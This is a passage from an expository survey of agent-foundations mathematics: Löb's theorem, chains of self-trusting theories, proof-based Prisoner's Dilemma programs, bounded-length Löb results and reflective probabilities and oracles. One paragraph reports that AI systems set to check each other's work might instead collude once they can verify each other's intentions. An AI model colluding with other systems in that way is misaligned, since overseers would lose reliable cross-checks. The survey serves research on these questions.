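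Albert Visser showed in 1988 that each theory in a computable chain can prove the full soundness schema for the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built this kind of chain 25 years later, and Łełyk and Walsh's version of Visser's proof uses almost the same device. The theories' claims that their successors are sound stop at the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF, a slightly weaker set theory than ZFC. Visser's theories are consistent but not 1-consistent, so they prove false Σ1 sentences.

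Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh found the boundary between these results. A program can list a chain of 1-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent, but no program can list such a chain for 2-consistency. A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 or Π2 sentences, so agents in a 1-consistency chain could trust their successors about "it eventually does Y" and "it answers every request". They would need a 2-consistency chain to trust them about "from some time on it always does Z", which is Σ2.

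The button story fits this boundary. When the agents have a halting oracle, the false theorem "some later agent presses the button" is Σ2. Each theory can derive it using only the soundness of the next theory for Σ2 sentences, which is equivalent to 2-consistency. So the story in effect proves the negative result for theories that contain PA. If a program can list a chain of such theories, and each proves the 2-consistency of the next, then all of them prove a false Σ2 sentence and none is 2-consistent.

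The positive result is compatible with the version of the story in which each agent has a time limit. The result may look impossible there because "some later agent presses the button" is only Σ1, but this sentence is true if the theories in the chain are 1-consistent. Each theory proves that a later agent will press the button, and one does, because it runs out of time before finding the proof that would let it wait. This happens infinitely often, whatever program sets the limits.

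Łełyk and Walsh's own proofs of such limits show why the boundary is at 2. They take a weak but true theory of arithmetic, B, and add the claim D that a program lists a chain for 2-consistency.

1. We reason in B + D. The first theory of the chain, T₀, is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence.
2. One such sentence describes the rest of the chain: for every n from 1 on, there is a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent.
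3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. It is therefore consistent with the claim that T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on form a chain of the required kind, which implies D.
4. Since T₀ contains B, it follows that B + D is consistent.

B + D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false. With 1-consistency, step 2 would fail because T₀ would be guaranteed to be consistent only with true Π1 sentences, and "for every n there is a proof" is Π2.

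Antonio Montalbán and V. Yu. Shavrukov asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist if the program that lists it had a halting oracle. Łełyk and Walsh's answer, from December 2025, depends on how the chain is specified. If each theory is given as a program that lists its axioms, the oracle does not help, provided that each theory proves that there is a next one, but a more complex, Π2 definition of the chain does work. If a single formula instead defines which axioms belong to which theory, a Π1 formula is enough, but a Σ1 formula is not. None of this helps a line of agents that compute their successors' axioms, because an ordinary program could list their chain of theories.

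A similar limit applies to theories that cover sets of numbers as well as numbers. Walsh (2021), in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, considers Π¹₁ sentences, which state that every set of numbers meets some arithmetical condition. There is no endless chain of sufficiently strong theories in which each theory is sound for these sentences and proves that the next is too. Each theory would have a larger proof-theoretic ordinal than the next, and ordinals cannot descend forever, which is the same reason the first chains of agents ended.

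### Whether only infinite futures cause trouble

The button story needs an endless line of agents, and some critics think it poses no problem. They see its reasoning as induction without a base case, since each agent relies on the next and none relies on an actual press. If every line of successors must end, the last agent presses the button. A finite universe would guarantee an end, as would a counter that each agent must set lower than its parent did.

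But the end has to appear in the agents' theories as well as in the world. If a real line of agents stops after a million handovers but their theories describe an endless line, each agent waits for the same reason as before, and the last one shuts down without pressing the button. A counter would prevent this, but it would also bring back the descending levels, and with them a limit on the number of handovers.

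Defenders of the paradox add that people immediately see that someone must press the button, even in the infinite case. If a formal system misses this, it has not captured how people reason, and we should find out what is missing before we rely on it. Critics answer that many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems, and that it is unreasonable to demand correct answers there. The defenders' point seems stronger when designers use an endless future to model a long but finite one, because the false theorem then affects real decisions.

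Another reply changes the goal so that later presses are worth less, for example by making a press at step t worth 0.9ᵗ. An agent that requires a proof that waiting is worth at least 0.01 then needs a proof that someone presses the button by step 43. A machine can check that claim, and no consistent theory that contains PA proves it if it is false. A press at an infinite time in a nonstandard model does not meet the 0.01 threshold, because it is worth less than any positive ordinary fraction.

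However, discounting implies that for some t, a wonderful civilization that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends, which many people would reject. A milder condition is that if the goal fails, the failure must show after finitely many steps. This condition allows the goal "civilization never ends", which the consistency chain can handle, but still excludes "someone eventually presses the button".

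### From proofs to expected payoffs

By 2025, research on tiling agents had turned from proofs to expected payoffs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if agents that follow it trust their later selves. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that tiling results might be easier to prove there. Demski and colleagues sketch several such results for updateless decision theory.

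The simplest concerns a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Suppose the world is fair, meaning that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior, not on how the agent produces that behavior. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every response and no agent has to trust another's future choices.

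UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, only when that response is needed, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice. Before the second choice, its memory of the first is erased and it is told that this is the second try. Two green choices earn $10, two red ones earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. An agent with such coordination problems might want to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1, so any tiling theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't have them.

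Given such an assumption and four others, Demski and colleagues argue that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself:

1. Suppose a modification would force the agent to respond in a certain way to a later observation. By assumption, it is worth as much as pretending to make the modification and then responding in that way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and a response later.
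3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it takes the best action now and lets its later self choose by the usual rule.

The third step requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later self's choice will be, though it need not know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be relaxed but not removed for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

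Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice. The agent in the third step has to form expectations about its own expectations, and the sketches do not show how it can do this without contradiction. A realistic agent would also have limited time to think, and if it learns mathematics by logical induction, its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Such beliefs are a serious problem for updateless decision theory, which judges every action by the agent's initial beliefs.

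## Cooperation by proof and the effect of limiting proof length (2013–2022)

Agents may also need to trust programs that they did not build and whose interests conflict with theirs. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Defection is therefore the standard game-theoretic choice in a single round, even though both players would get more if both cooperated than if both defected.

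The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither side can gain by submitting a different program. But two CliqueBots that differ only in the name of a variable defect against each other.

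### FairBot

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs, in work that began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their program FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. (Like the agents with a halting oracle, this FairBot is an idealization.)

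Suppose A and B are two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does. It may seem that each would have to wait for the other, but Löb's theorem settles the matter:

1. Suppose PA proves that A and B both cooperate.
2. Then PA proves that B cooperates, so A cooperates. It also proves that A cooperates, so B cooperates.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate."
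4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent does too, and PA is sound.

### Why PrudentBot has to assume Con(PA)

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Bárász and colleagues consider this a flaw, and warn against treating every such opponent as a person who deserves kindness. For example, a cold virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital. It almost never does, but people don't repay it by infecting their friends.

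A program that considers only proofs about the current match cannot do better. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates, because PA can verify the proof that FairBot needs. Such a program cannot distinguish an opponent that provably cooperates from CooperateBot, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

PrudentBot therefore also considers how its opponent would treat DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions are met:

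- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second condition needs the stronger theory even when the opponent is as simple as FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove from DefectBot's code that it defects, so PA proves that it cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot, and against its own copies for the same reason.

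Given Con(PA), FairBot and PrudentBot both meet the second condition. Only the first condition remains, and the argument from Löb's theorem leads to cooperation. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

Even PA + Con(PA) cannot always prove that a program defects against DefectBot. The discussion *is there only one fairbot* considers a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its copies. But PA + Con(PA) would have to prove its own consistency to prove that the program defects against DefectBot. It cannot do this, so PrudentBot defects against the program.

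### A ladder of possible worlds

Bárász and colleagues call FairBot, PrudentBot and similar programs modal agents. Whether a modal agent cooperates depends on a formula that mentions the opponent's behavior only inside a □, as in "PA proves that the opponent cooperates". The formula may also refer to the opponent's matches with simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. Provability logic can then be used to compute what any two modal agents do, without searching for proofs.

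The main axiom of this logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, is a version of Löb's theorem: □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay proved that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability in PA, meaning that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

For modal agents, we can picture the possible worlds of GL as a ladder with rungs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula □A is true on a rung if A is true on every lower rung. There is nothing below rung 0, so every □A is true there, even □(0 = 1). An agent's move on each rung depends only on what happens on lower rungs, so we can work out every move uniquely from the bottom up. After finitely many rungs, the moves stop changing, and the move that persists is the one the agent actually makes.

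In a match between FairBot and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), FairBot cooperates if it can prove that CUPOD cooperates, and otherwise defects. CUPOD defects if it can prove that FairBot defects, and otherwise cooperates. On rung 0 everything counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. On rung 1, a statement counts as provable only if it was true on rung 0. CUPOD didn't cooperate there and FairBot didn't defect, so FairBot now defects and CUPOD cooperates. Their moves stay the same on every later rung, because rung 0 lies below those rungs too. In the actual match, FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, the reverse of what happens on rung 0.

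| Match | Rung 0 | Rung 1 | Rung 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot's move against CUPOD | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| CUPOD's move against FairBot | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

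The rungs correspond to nonstandard models of PA. Rung 0 describes the models of T*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). Rung 1 describes models in which PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, and so on. All these theories are consistent in N, so N lies above every rung, which is why the move that persists up the ladder is the one the agent actually makes.

In *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, Henk explains why □ behaves this way. Some models of PA can define other models of PA inside themselves, together with a formula that expresses truth in the inner model. A sentence □A is true in a model M exactly when A is true in every model that M defines in this way. A model of T* cannot define any such inner model, because PA would then be consistent according to the model of T*. Every □A is therefore true in a model of T*, since there is no inner model where A is false. *Provability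 logic* (2021) starts from a similar reading of □ and proves a version of Gödel's second theorem about the existence of models instead of proofs.

The low rungs can affect the real outcome. Bárász and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. Each defects on rungs 0 to K whatever its opponent does, so on those rungs it is indistinguishable from DefectBot. Above rung K, it cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated with it on every rung from K up to the one just below. If K is large enough, an opponent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defection by rung K, and WaitFairBot then never cooperates. So any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBots. This is one of several reasons Bárász and colleagues doubt that any modal agent is the best in a useful sense.

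### How an unsound FairBot is betrayed

FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on PA proving no false claims about its opponent's move. When the opponent is a modal agent, it is enough for FairBot's theory to be Σ1-sound, for the same reason as with Nesov's rule, but consistency alone is not enough.

Suppose a FairBot uses T* instead of PA. Its opponent cooperates if T* yields a contradiction, and otherwise defects.

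1. T* proves that T* is inconsistent, as we saw when we first introduced this theory.
2. T* therefore proves that the opponent cooperates.
3. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
4. T* is in fact consistent, so the opponent defects. It gets 3, and FairBot gets 0.

For provability in T*, N is on rung 1 of the ladder and no longer above all the rungs, because T* is consistent but proves itself inconsistent. The programs therefore actually behave as they do on rung 1. FairBot cooperates there, as it does on rung 0, but the opponent cooperates only on rung 0. A FairBot that used PA would defect against the corresponding opponent, which looks for a contradiction in PA. A PrudentBot that used T* and T* + Con(T*) would also go wrong, cooperating with CooperateBot as it does on rung 1 in the table.

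Matches against familiar programs might not reveal the fault in the faulty FairBot. The usual argument shows that it cooperates with its own copies and with a FairBot that uses PA. It also correctly defects against DefectBot.

The betrayal requires an opponent that no ordinary program can fully imitate. A real search for a contradiction in T* would run forever and never defect, unless the rules of the game count running forever as defection. If the opponent instead stops after a fixed number of steps and defects, its move is the result of a finite calculation, and a consistent theory like T* proves nothing false about such calculations. A FairBot with a consistent theory is therefore safe against programs that always finish.

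### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

A FairBot that runs on a real computer also has to finish its search for a proof. Critch (2016) analyzed FairBot_k, which looks only at proofs with at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the same kind of program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

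For any fixed k, limiting proofs to k symbols rules out the infinite ones. Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, and PA can check each by calculation, so all models of PA agree on whether a given sentence has a proof within the limit. A model of T* still contains an infinite "proof" of 0 = 1, but that proof exceeds the limit.

The limit can also prevent an agent from proving how its opponent will act. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

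One might expect the limit to stop two FairBots from cooperating as well, since reasoning about reasoning about reasoning seems to need unlimited space. Critch showed that it does not. Write □ₘA for "A has a proof in PA with at most m symbols". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

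How fast f must grow depends on how many more symbols it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write out the proof itself. Let E(m) be a length within which PA can verify any proof of m symbols. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because writing down k takes about log k symbols. For the usual proof systems, E grows no faster than some power of m, so f(k) = k is fast enough.

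The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of proof length. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula S(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose S(k) has such a proof. If we add a proof that this proof exists, we get a proof of p(k). For large k it has at most f(k) symbols, so p(k) is true by assumption.
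3. PA therefore proves S(k) for all large k at once. To get a proof of S(k) for one particular k, we only have to insert k into this general proof. The result has a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than g(k) for large k.
4. PA can verify this too. By step 1, it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂.

To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds and the two programs cooperate for every k above the threshold. The same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if their limits are high enough, even though each cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing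 resources do not cause such surprises.

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) extends the result to agents whose programs differ and who decide whether to cooperate based on proofs about each other's code. The permitted length of a proof grows with the length of the opponent's code, since the proof has to describe that code.

Real agents are guaranteed to cooperate only if they can search far enough to reach the threshold; otherwise, each may fail to find the proof and defect. The search can also be extremely slow. Critch and colleagues' agents try all strings in alphabetical order, so each symbol added to the maximum length multiplies the search time by the size of the alphabet. Critch and colleagues expect their results to apply to practical provers, which use better search methods.

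Stevens's *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016) raised a different worry, that k̂ might be a nonstandard number. An agent that reasons in first-order logic cannot tell whether it is "working in" a nonstandard model. If it is, Stevens argued, all the sufficiently large limits might be infinite, and real FairBots would never find the proof. But in Critch's theorem, k̂ is outside the provability statement. It is an ordinary number that depends on the lengths of particular finite proofs, and the programs run in ordinary time whatever models their theory has. The worry would be justified for an agent that used an unsound theory and had proved only that some threshold exists, because that theorem could be false, like the theorem of T* that a contradiction exists.

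### Very long proofs and numbers that are too large to reach

The limit on length also changes what PrudentBot has to assume. "FairBot_k defects against DefectBot" is true if no proof of at most k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove this by checking every string of at most k symbols, so a PrudentBot with a much higher limit than its opponent does not need Con(PA). A contributor to *yet more modal combat* suggested the same method for a program with a weak and a strong proof search, in which the strong search is long enough to confirm that the weak one finds nothing.

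Let Con_k(PA) be the sentence "no proof in PA with at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can prove this sentence by checking every string of at most k symbols, but the length of that proof is exponential in k. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that PA also has a much shorter proof, with length at most polynomial in k. For some fixed ε > 0, every PA proof of Con_k(PA) has at least k^ε symbols once k is large. This lower bound is a finite counterpart of Gödel's second theorem. PA + Con(PA) can prove Con_k(PA) with little more than the symbols needed to write k.

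Rohit Parikh had shown in 1971 that even an inconsistent theory can be reliable for short proofs. Parikh added a new property, "feasible", to arithmetic. Zero is feasible, and so are the successors, sums and products of feasible numbers, but a certain enormous number N is not. Induction does not apply to the new property. The theory is inconsistent because one can prove that N is feasible by counting up from 0. Some proofs are much shorter than counting, but if N is a tall enough tower of powers, even the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. If a sentence does not mention feasibility and has a sufficiently short proof in this theory, ordinary arithmetic also proves it.

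In Parikh's theory, N acts much like an infinite number in a nonstandard model. Every number we can reach by a short proof is feasible, and N is larger than all of them. Length limits therefore do not entirely remove the problem of false theorems.

FairBot_k with the theory T* also cooperates with the opponent that betrayed the unlimited FairBot, for any reasonable k. T* has a short proof of its own inconsistency, which follows almost directly from the extra axiom, and FairBot_k finds that proof. The bound k limits the length of the proofs but not the size of the numbers they are about, so a short proof can still reach a false conclusion about the opponent's unlimited search.

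Now suppose the opponent searches only the strings of at most N symbols, so it always finishes. It cooperates if it finds a contradiction in PA and otherwise defects. Give FairBot_k the theory PA + ¬Con_N(PA). This theory is inconsistent, since PA refutes the extra axiom, but by Pudlák's lower bound the refutation is very long if N is large. With a much smaller k, FairBot_k never finds the refutation. It quickly proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates. The opponent eventually finishes its search for a contradiction, finds none, and defects. FairBot_k can therefore be exploited using a finite number that is too large for its proofs to reach, without any infinite number.

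Such a trap is slow, because the opponent's search takes time exponential in N. Suppose instead that a faster opponent defects after t steps, and that FairBot_k has a proof of at most k symbols that this opponent cooperates. The theory can also prove that the opponent defects, by following its t steps. Together, the two proofs form a contradiction not much longer than k symbols plus the record of a t-step calculation. If the theory has no contradiction of that length, FairBot_k is safe from this opponent. A designer who limits both proof length and running times therefore needs less than full consistency, but the axioms must have no contradiction up to a length well beyond what the agent can search.

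### Later work on programs that read each other

Critch and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to produce length-limited versions of all the modal agents. The match between FairBot and CUPOD shows the difficulty. With unlimited proofs, the ladder gives the outcome in a few lines, but the outcome with limited proofs remained an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked their results in the proof assistant Lean 4. A few of their other theorems give an outcome only if certain proofs are short enough, and whether they are is still unknown. They assume throughout that the programs' proof system is sound, so their Lean proofs do not cover a program that searches for proofs in a theory like T*.

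Duclaux and colleagues also point out that cooperation between programs is not always desirable. Some safety methods have AI systems check each other's work, and systems that can verify each other's intentions might collude instead.

Other designs depend less on Löb's theorem. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are the same statement, so the proof is trivial.

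Programs can also cooperate without using proofs. The note's εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but at every level the program has probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The chain therefore ends after about 1/ε levels on average, and both programs cooperate. A false axiom cannot affect the program's choice, because that choice depends on what its opponent does in an actual run. However, the program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, and it gets stuck if its opponent's program never finishes.

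*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* favors simulation because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld, who devised εGroundedFairBot, has also argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-designed proof search can be faster, because it can first try the hypotheses that would resolve the loop in which each program reasons about the other.

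## Self-referential probabilities that exclude the standard numbers (2013–2026)

An agent needs probabilities for the many questions it can't settle by proof or simulation. In 2013 Paul Christiano proposed that probabilities might also remove the Löbian obstacle. A theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it might be able to describe its own probabilities for them. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, recounts how four people at a week-long MIRI workshop showed that one version of the idea after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed to work. The probabilities they wanted do exist, but they all rule out the standard numbers.

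### Probability in place of truth

By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory that contains arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Suppose a theory had a formula True(x) and proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ (inside the brackets, φ stands for its code). The diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True(λ), which contradicts True(λ) ↔ λ. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) mentions the two usual responses. One is to define truth for each language only in a larger language. The other is to accept that the liar is neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences about truth also lack a truth value. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász instead assigned probabilities to sentences.

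They start with a theory T and a function P that assigns a number to every sentence. P is coherent if there is a probability measure on models such that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. Logical truths then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

Next they add a symbol, here written prob, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. The reflection principle requires prob to describe P. For every sentence φ, including those that contain prob, and all rational numbers a and b:

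if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < prob(φ) < b) = 1.

The principle lets P describe its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly, because an exact principle would lead to a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to prob(G) < 1. If P(G) were less than 1, reflection would give probability 1 to prob(G) < 1, and so to G, which is a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1. An exact principle would then give probability 1 to prob(G) = 1, and so probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. The finite-precision principle avoids this second contradiction because it only gives probability 1 to statements like prob(G) > 0.999.

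Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A reflective P gives this sentence probability 0.3. P also gives probability 0.3 to the statement that the sentence's probability is very slightly below 0.3, probability 0.7 to the statement that it is not below 0.3, and probability 1 to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem:

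1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms of T, which do not mention prob.
2. For each P in A, list the true statements of the form a < prob(φ) < b about P, and let f(P) be the set of functions in A that give all of them probability 1. This set is never empty. We can take any model of T, interpret prob in it as P, and give that model probability 1.
3. Any weighted average of two functions in f(P) is also in f(P). Together with some facts about limits, this allows us to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which yields a P that belongs to its own f(P). That P satisfies the reflection principle.

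The theorem provides no way to compute P.

### Why the standard numbers get probability zero

Fallenstein later proved that every coherent, reflective P gives probability zero to the models whose numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof uses the same sentence G and assumes that T contains PA.

1. P(G) = 1, since we have just seen that a smaller value leads to a contradiction.
2. For each ordinary n, P(G) is therefore greater than 1 − 1/n, and reflection gives probability 1 to prob(G) > 1 − 1/n.
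3. For each n, the models that violate this inequality have total probability zero. The measure is countably additive, which means that the probabilities of countably many separate sets add up to the probability of their union. The models that violate the inequality for at least one n therefore also have total probability zero.
4. G has probability 1, so the models in which prob(G) is not less than 1 have total probability zero too.
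5. In all the remaining models, 1 − prob(G) is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. T proves that every positive quantity is greater than 1/m for some number m. Each of these models therefore contains such an m, and it is infinite.

The sentences with probability 1 thus form a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent. The theory includes "for some m, prob(G) < 1 − 1/m", but it also includes "prob(G) ≥ 1 − 1/n" for each standard number n.

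These errors need not affect plain arithmetic. The existence proof still works when T is the set of all truths about N, and P then gives probability 1 to every true sentence that does not mention prob, including those about whether a program halts. No machine could list such a T, but the example shows that reflection does not by itself force P to be wrong about ordinary programs. In this respect P can be better than the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, which all falsely prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

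Compactness makes it impossible to give up countable additivity, as step 3 suggests, for a measure that covers all models. If a sentence's models split into infinitely many separate parts, each defined by a sentence, all but finitely many are empty, so finite additivity guarantees countable additivity. But we can define a measure on the standard models alone, allowing every interpretation of prob. Let T be the set of sentences true in all of them, and give the standard models of each sentence φ the weight P(φ). This measure is finitely additive and satisfies a version of the reflection principle. It gives weight 1 to G and to each inequality in step 2, although no standard model satisfies them all. The same thing happens in a lottery with one ticket for every natural number if each ticket has probability zero of winning but some ticket is sure to win.

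The finitely additive measure doesn't change the value of P(φ) for any sentence φ, so the sentences with probability 1 are still ω-inconsistent, and an agent that acts on P makes the same choices.

### Near certainty that someone will press the button

Fallenstein also showed that the probabilistic logic fails in the button story, where each agent in an endless line can leave the button for a later agent to press. In a short version of the argument, Lᵢ is the statement "some agent after agent i presses the button". Agent i can look up the values of P and presses the button unless P(Lᵢ) is at least 0.99.

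1. Suppose P(Lᵢ) is less than 0.99 for some i. Every agent after agent i + 1 is also after agent i, so P(Lᵢ₊₁) is less than 0.99 too.
2. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to prob(Lᵢ₊₁) < 0.99, and therefore to agent i + 1 pressing the button.
3. P(Lᵢ) is then 1, contrary to our assumption.

So P(Lᵢ) is at least 0.99 for every i, and nobody presses the button. If P(Lᵢ) is always above 0.99, reflection also gives probability 1 to the statement that any given agent with a finite number doesn't press it. P then puts all the probability of a press on agents with infinite numbers. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 1 would not help, because the same argument applies.

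The logic does not provide general self-trust either. In any model where prob is coherent, gives the axioms of T probability 1, and satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences, the argument that P(G) = 1 applies to prob, so prob(G) is 1 and G is false. But P(G) is 1, so P gives these models probability zero. An agent that uses P therefore gives probability zero to the combination of properties that was supposed to justify trusting a copy of itself.

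Infinitesimal probabilities can also distort a single choice. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described a version of the five-and-ten problem. Let H be equivalent to prob(H) < 0.1, so that P(H) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if H is false and 0 if H is true, while action B yields 5. Action A is worth 9 on average. But suppose P assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B. Then prob can assign A a positive infinitesimal probability, and the expected payoff of A depends on the ratio between two infinitesimals. The reflection principle does not constrain that ratio, so the probability of H given A can be above 0.5. Action A then seems worth less than 5, and the agent takes B, consistent with P's assignment.

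### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applied the same idea to programs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?" M can flip coins and consult the same oracle, but it must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

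The oracle's random answers prevent the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all such programs.

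An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. If their expected payoffs are u₀ and u₁, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The payoffs may depend on other agents that use the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other and choose the best response, but with a reflective oracle, both players choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

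*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to construct strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the game. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but may never be able to determine how close an approximation is.

Reflective oracles also allow an endless line of agents to leave the button alone. The program Bᵢ is meant to return 1 if agent i or a later agent presses the button. A program that checked the agents one by one might run forever, in which case the oracle's guarantees wouldn't cover it. So Bᵢ instead uses the oracle to produce a random bit that is 1 with the same probability as "agent i presses the button or Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1". Agent i must press the button if Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 with probability less than 1, and otherwise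 may press it or not.

If Bᵢ returned 1 with probability less than 1, so would Bᵢ₊₁. Agent i would therefore press the button, and Bᵢ would return 1 for certain, which is a contradiction. So every Bᵢ returns 1 for certain. Each agent is then sure that a later agent will press the button, and is free not to press it. An oracle under which no agent presses the button meets all the conditions, because each Bᵢ returns 1 just because Bᵢ₊₁ does. The example involves no infinite number, yet the certainty never has to come from an actual press. Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which very late actions hardly affect the payoff, much like the discounting proposed for proof-based agents.

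### Truth predicates with no standard model

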